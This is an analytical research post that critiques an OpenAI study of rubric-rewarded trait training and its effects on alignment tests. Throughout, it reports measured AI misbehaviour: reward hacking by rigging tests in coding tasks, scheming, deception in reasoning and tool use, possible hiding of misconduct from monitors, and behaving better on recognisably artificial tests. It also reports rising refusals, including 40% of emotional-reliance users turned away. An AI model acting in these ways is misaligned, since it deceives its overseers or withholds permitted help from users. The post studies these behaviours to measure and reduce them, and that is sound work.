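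A language model wrote each training conversation from a description of one trait and one of twelve domains, which range from medicine and law to games and creative writing. Behaving well in these conversations takes more than generic helpfulness or a flat refusal. In one, a warehouse director wants the status lights on 620 robots to look brighter before a VIP visit in 50 minutes. The brightness is part of the firmware, and most of the robots are in the middle of a job.

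Each conversation has its own rubric, a short list of things a good answer should do. In the robot conversation, the answer should propose the lowest-risk workable plan, limit any update to a few robots that are charging, set clear conditions for aborting, and state the remaining risk plainly.

### Rubrics and preference models

A rubric grader is a language model that checks an answer against each criterion. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets,

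$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. With equal weights, a plan for the robots that meets three of the four criteria earns 0.75. (Jagadeesh and colleagues don't give their own formula.)

A learned preference model also returns a number, but it has no written criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that rubric scores for two answers show which one the rubric favours, but a preference between them doesn't show which criteria either answer met. *CDRRM* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics, argues that learned rewards are prone to reward hacking because they are opaque.

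Rubric grading still relies on an LLM judge, with the same faults as other LLM judges. A policy could also learn to end every answer with a sentence about remaining risk, because rubrics so often ask for one. But a developer can at least read the rubric to see what the reward was meant to encourage.

This also limits the experiment's evidence about reward models. It shows that rewarding particular conduct can change a policy. Others could use the same design to test a learned reward model, but nobody has yet done so with a preference model.

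### Replacing 5% of the training data

OpenAI trained the baseline policy on its standard mix of reinforcement learning data. In each of the other runs, it replaced 5% of that mix with different material.

| Run | The other 5% | Reward on that 5% | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | Conversations in all twelve domains | Traits | Better on 44 of 53 tests |
| No health or science | Conversations in the other domains | Traits | Better on health and mental-health tests |
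| Health only | Health conversations | Beneficial behaviour | Better on 17 of 19 tests |
| Helpfulness | Same conversations as the trait run | Generic helpfulness | No significant gain on 10 tests |

On new conversations about the first seven traits, the trait policy scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. This test closely resembles the training data, so the result mainly confirms that training changed the behavior it targeted.

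The 53 other tests come from many research groups and use different formats and graders. They cover deception, scheming, reward hacking, safety and health, and include MASK, MACHIAVELLI and PropensityBench. The average gain was 9.1 points. After correction for multiple testing, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant. The paper doesn't list all the scores, so it isn't clear which tests the policy did significantly worse on. The policy improved on a test of deceptive tool use, although the trait data wasn't designed to train behaviour with tools. This is encouraging given the failures of chat-trained models in agent tasks.

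The two runs with restricted domains checked whether the policy improved only because the training conversations resembled the tests. The policy trained without health or science conversations still improved on health tests, some of which used rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained only on health conversations improved on tests of coding and deception. Its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 13.6% to 40.0% on coding tasks designed to encourage it, and its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. A gain of 3.7 points on a test of general misalignment could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

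The health-only run changed the data as well as the reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues mention that models trained on a lot of health data tend to do especially well on alignment tests, so the conversations themselves may have helped. Separating the two effects would require a run with the same health conversations and a different reward, and they didn't report one.

### Changing only the reward

The main trait run is ambiguous in the same way, because its policy was trained on difficult, realistic dilemmas that were not in the baseline's training. That training might have helped regardless of the reward.

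So Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another copy on the same conversations, but rewarded it for generic helpfulness and following instructions. They compared it with the baseline on ten tests:

- five of alignment and general conduct: answers to alignment questions, compliance with OpenAI's specification for its models, deception about images and other media, unnecessary requests for clarification, and general misalignment;
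- five of health and mental health: an internal version of HealthBench, medical questions, mental-health support, disallowed mental-health content, and users' emotional reliance on the chatbot.

The trait policy improved significantly on seven of the ten, while the helpfulness policy improved significantly on none (every corrected p-value was at least 0.75).

This is the best evidence in the paper that the reward changed the policy's behaviour. The two policies had the same starting model, conversations and computation, so none of those can explain the difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also changed only the reward in their sycophancy experiment, but they used a small model and measured one kind of behaviour.

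The significance tests allow for chance variation between test questions but not between training runs, and the paper describes only one run of each kind. An unlucky baseline run would therefore make every comparison with it look good. But one unlucky run would not explain why the helpfulness policy scored close to the baseline while three separate runs that rewarded beneficial behaviour all beat it.

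I would expect most of the trait policy's advantage to survive a repeat of the experiment.

The choice of tests is a weakness. None of the ten tests covers reward hacking, scheming or tool use, so the improvements that matter most for agents have no such control. Half of them are about health, where a policy can score higher by knowing more or being more careful about facts.

The generic reward may also have had little effect on training. Razin and colleagues proved that a policy learns very slowly when all its answers to a prompt get nearly the same score. OpenAI's models are already generally helpful, so a generic reward may have barely distinguished between their answers, while criteria written for one conversation probably distinguished between them better. The paper doesn't report whether the helpfulness score rose during training. If the score didn't rise, the helpfulness run was close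 to a baseline with slightly less data, and it would have matched the baseline whatever values the reward contained. A stronger control would use equally detailed rubrics about something other than conduct, such as clear organisation.

The two policies may also differ in answer length. A rubric with several criteria encourages answers that cover more points, and the graders of health tests may favor such answers too. In all six published examples that compare the two policies, the trait policy's answer is longer than the baseline's, although OpenAI shortened the answers for print. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to rid models of emergent misalignment almost at once. Jagadeesh and colleagues report no control for length.

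OpenAI compared each policy with the baseline but didn't compare the policies with each other. If the margin of error is 4 points, a gain of 5 points is significant and a gain of 3 is not, even though the gains differ by only 2 points. The high p-values suggest that the helpfulness policy's gains were tiny, but a direct comparison would have been easy to report.

### Better at science and coding too

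The trait policy also did better on tests of capability.

| Test | Baseline | Trait policy | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | 4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% | 4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | 7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | 1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

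Jagadeesh and colleagues present these scores as evidence that the training didn't damage the policy's abilities. The scores are good evidence of that, and they make it unlikely that the policy behaved better only because it could do less. But they also raise the possibility that greater ability produced some of the higher alignment scores.

The helpfulness run could have shown whether greater ability explains the trait policy's better conduct, but the paper reports that run's scores only on the ten conduct and health tests. If the helpfulness policy had gained as much on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro as the trait policy did, greater ability could not explain why only the trait policy behaved better. If it had stayed at the baseline's level, the trait reward would have raised both ability and conduct, and separating the two effects would take more work. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*,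 a related OpenAI study, ran GPQA and a coding test on all three models it compared.

Capability probably contributed to the health results, since the largest gains were in being factually accurate, avoiding errors and giving clinically appropriate guidance, which all depend partly on knowledge.

Increased capability is a much less likely explanation for the whole 9.1-point gain. Scores on GPQA, HMMT and SWE-Bench Pro rose by 5.5 points on average, so each point of capability would have had to add about 1.6 points on the 53 tests. The trait policy also improved on MASK, MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy, where Ren and colleagues found that more capable models generally did worse, though that pattern is only a rough guide to the effect of extra capability here.

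Better conduct could also raise capability scores. A coding agent that stops rigging tests has to solve the problem properly, so it might score higher on SWE-Bench Pro without gaining any new skill.

### Refusals

The trait policy refused more often than the baseline, in 23.9% of alignment test cases compared with 13.2%, and in 2.7% of everyday chats compared with 1.5%. Because a refusal can score well on a test of harm or deception, Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared the two policies on only the cases where neither refused. The trait policy did better on 19 of 20 tests, by 11.0 points on average.

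Seven of those 20 tests measure the trained traits themselves. The average gain was 19.9 points on those seven and 6.1 points on the other 13. The table shows eight of the 13.

| Test | Refusals, baseline → trait policy | Score when neither refused |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking in impossible coding tasks | 3.4% → 1.7% | 14.5 → 36.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 7.0% → 40.0% | 87.4 → 100.0 |
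| Medical questions | 0.7% → 8.5% | 33.8 → 41.7 |
| Avoiding deceptive tool use | 14.5% → 30.6% | 5.0 → 12.2 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's specification | 13.5% → 24.1% | 79.2 → 80.8 |
| Avoiding deception about images and other media | 8.3% → 15.9% | 61.7 → 62.9 |
| Anti-scheming | 27.3% → 37.4% | 54.9 → 55.1 |
| Avoiding deception in reasoning | 11.5% → 17.7% | 61.3 → 61.0 |

The gain in avoiding reward hacking is large and clearly doesn't come from refusals, which became rarer. For scheming and two of the three kinds of deception, almost no gain remains when cases in which at least one policy refused are excluded. An appendix reports that misaligned behaviour on the anti-scheming test fell from 68.0% to 39.4% overall, so most of that drop seems to come from the excluded cases.

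The drop still has value, because refusing is sometimes honest. In one published example, a user has only neighbourhood videos and activists' statements about a hospital explosion but wants an encyclopedia paragraph calling it a confirmed airstrike. The baseline wrote the paragraph and described the crater. The trait policy declined to call the airstrike confirmed and offered a version that attributed each claim to its source. Excluding refusals may remove this kind of good behaviour, and the matched comparison would then understate the improvement. The emotional reliance test is harder to interpret, because the policy turned away 40% of the users and may have been safe but not very useful to them.

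The result on impossible coding tasks also calls for some caution. The same appendix measures how easily another model can detect misbehaviour from the policy's reasoning and actions. Detection was about as good as for the baseline or better, which is some evidence that the trait policy hadn't just learned to hide misconduct. But on the impossible coding tasks, the misbehaviour rate in the appendix was 49.7% for the baseline and 47.3% for the trait policy. The paper doesn't explain why this rate barely moved when the other measure rose by 22 points.

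### Conversations from real users

Sixteen of the 53 tests draw on real use of OpenAI's products, with protections for users' privacy. Jagadeesh and colleagues included these partly because a policy might recognise artificial tests and behave better on them. The trait policy beat the baseline on 14 of the 16, by 3.6 points on average.

The overall average implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37 tests, roughly three times the 3.6-point gain on ordinary conversations. Evaluation awareness could explain the gap, but so could the prompts, since ordinary conversations give a model fewer chances to misbehave than scenarios written to tempt it. Either way, the 3.6-point gain is probably the better guide to what users would notice.

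### Are 53 tests really 53 pieces of evidence?

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether alignment tests all measure one underlying tendency, in which case 44 improvements would be little more than one improvement counted many times. They used 33 tests and 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107. If the scores had been unrelated, the average would almost always have fallen between −0.019 and 0.029, so the scores were related, but weakly. Even EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, which both measure reward hacking, were not strongly correlated. The first principal component explained 28.2% of the variation, far less than in the capability table by Ren and colleagues.

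Capability explains some of the connection. When the researchers removed the part of each score that a model's results in science, mathematics and coding would predict, the average correlation fell to 0.063. They interpret the remaining correlation as a sign of shared tendencies that training could strengthen. But such a small correlation is at least as good a sign that alignment consists largely of separate behaviours, and that a developer can't test two or three of them and assume the model will do well on the rest.

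Weak correlations still add up over many tests. If chance differences between training runs were correlated to the same degree, the average of $n$ tests would be as informative as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{53}{1 + 52 \times 0.107} \approx 8$$

independent ones. Eight is still a respectable number, and far more than most papers on reward models offer.

The trained traits overlap with some of the tests. Truthfulness is close to what MASK measures, and constraint-honest pragmatism is nearly the opposite of reward hacking. Across the models compared, the trait score correlated at 0.85 with OpenAI's factuality test and at 0.84 with DeceptionBench. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and consider it part of their hypothesis, because they expect a few broad traits to influence many behaviours.

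Subject matter is a poor guide to how far a test is from the training data. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on one value at a time and measured how each model's support for 66 values changed. How similar two values sounded barely correlated (0.05) with how much training on one affected support for the other. Similarity in the model's internal activity was a much better predictor (0.45). So a health conversation about admitting uncertainty and a coding task that tempts the model to cheat could produce similar activity inside the model.

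*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) used a model's internal activity to predict, before training, which unrelated prompts would bring out misalignment. The method worked in all twelve settings tested. OpenAI could use it to measure how far each of the 53 tests is from its trait data. Gains on the most distant tests would be the best evidence that training changed the model broadly.

### Pushing the policy towards harm

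Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested how the policy behaved when told to do harm, as OpenAI had with InstructGPT. On five health and mental-health tests, they told the models to play a particular character. When the character was a bad medical adviser, the baseline's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait policy's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. When the character was meant to draw out disallowed mental-health answers, the baseline's score fell to 0.184 and the trait policy's only to 0.423.

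The trait policy resisted bad instructions more than the baseline did but followed a good one about as readily. When told to act as a careful medical adviser, the baseline gained 0.088 and the trait policy 0.093. The trait policy's resistance is therefore hard to attribute to ability, such as having become worse at following instructions in general. The helpfulness policy would have been a useful third comparison.

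Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, to see whether other behaviour would deteriorate. The score on general misalignment fell by 0.36 in the comparison model and 0.08 in the trait policy, and the score on alignment questions fell by 0.46 and 0.07. These differences are large, but the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, and the researchers point out that any long run of it might have made a model's behaviour harder to change. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites the result but wrongly describes the comparison model as a compute-matched baseline.

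### A partial test by another group

No outside group appears to have repeated OpenAI's experiment. The closest work is by Khursheed and colleagues, who used gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They wrote three short constitutions with the same five rules, including honesty, avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They trained the model on documents about the rules and on example answers, then used reinforcement learning with a Claude model grading whether each answer followed the constitution.

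The trained models cheated less than the original on School of Reward Hacks, where the prompt reveals a grading method that can be exploited. They also gave fewer harmful answers to dangerous requests disguised as mathematics problems. They scored close to the original on GPQA and a test of instruction following, so greater ability is unlikely to explain these improvements.

The gains were less consistent than OpenAI's. On coding tasks that can't be passed without cheating, the trained models cheated about as often as the original. In scenarios that tempt an agent to do harm, two of the three trained models did harm somewhat more often than the original. Lying on MASK's factual questions fell after the first two stages of training, then returned almost to its starting level after reinforcement learning. A smaller model, a shorter run or a narrower set of rules could each explain the difference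 from OpenAI's results. Khursheed and colleagues compared their models with the original gpt-oss-20b and had no compute-matched baseline, so they can't say how much of any change came from the constitution reward.
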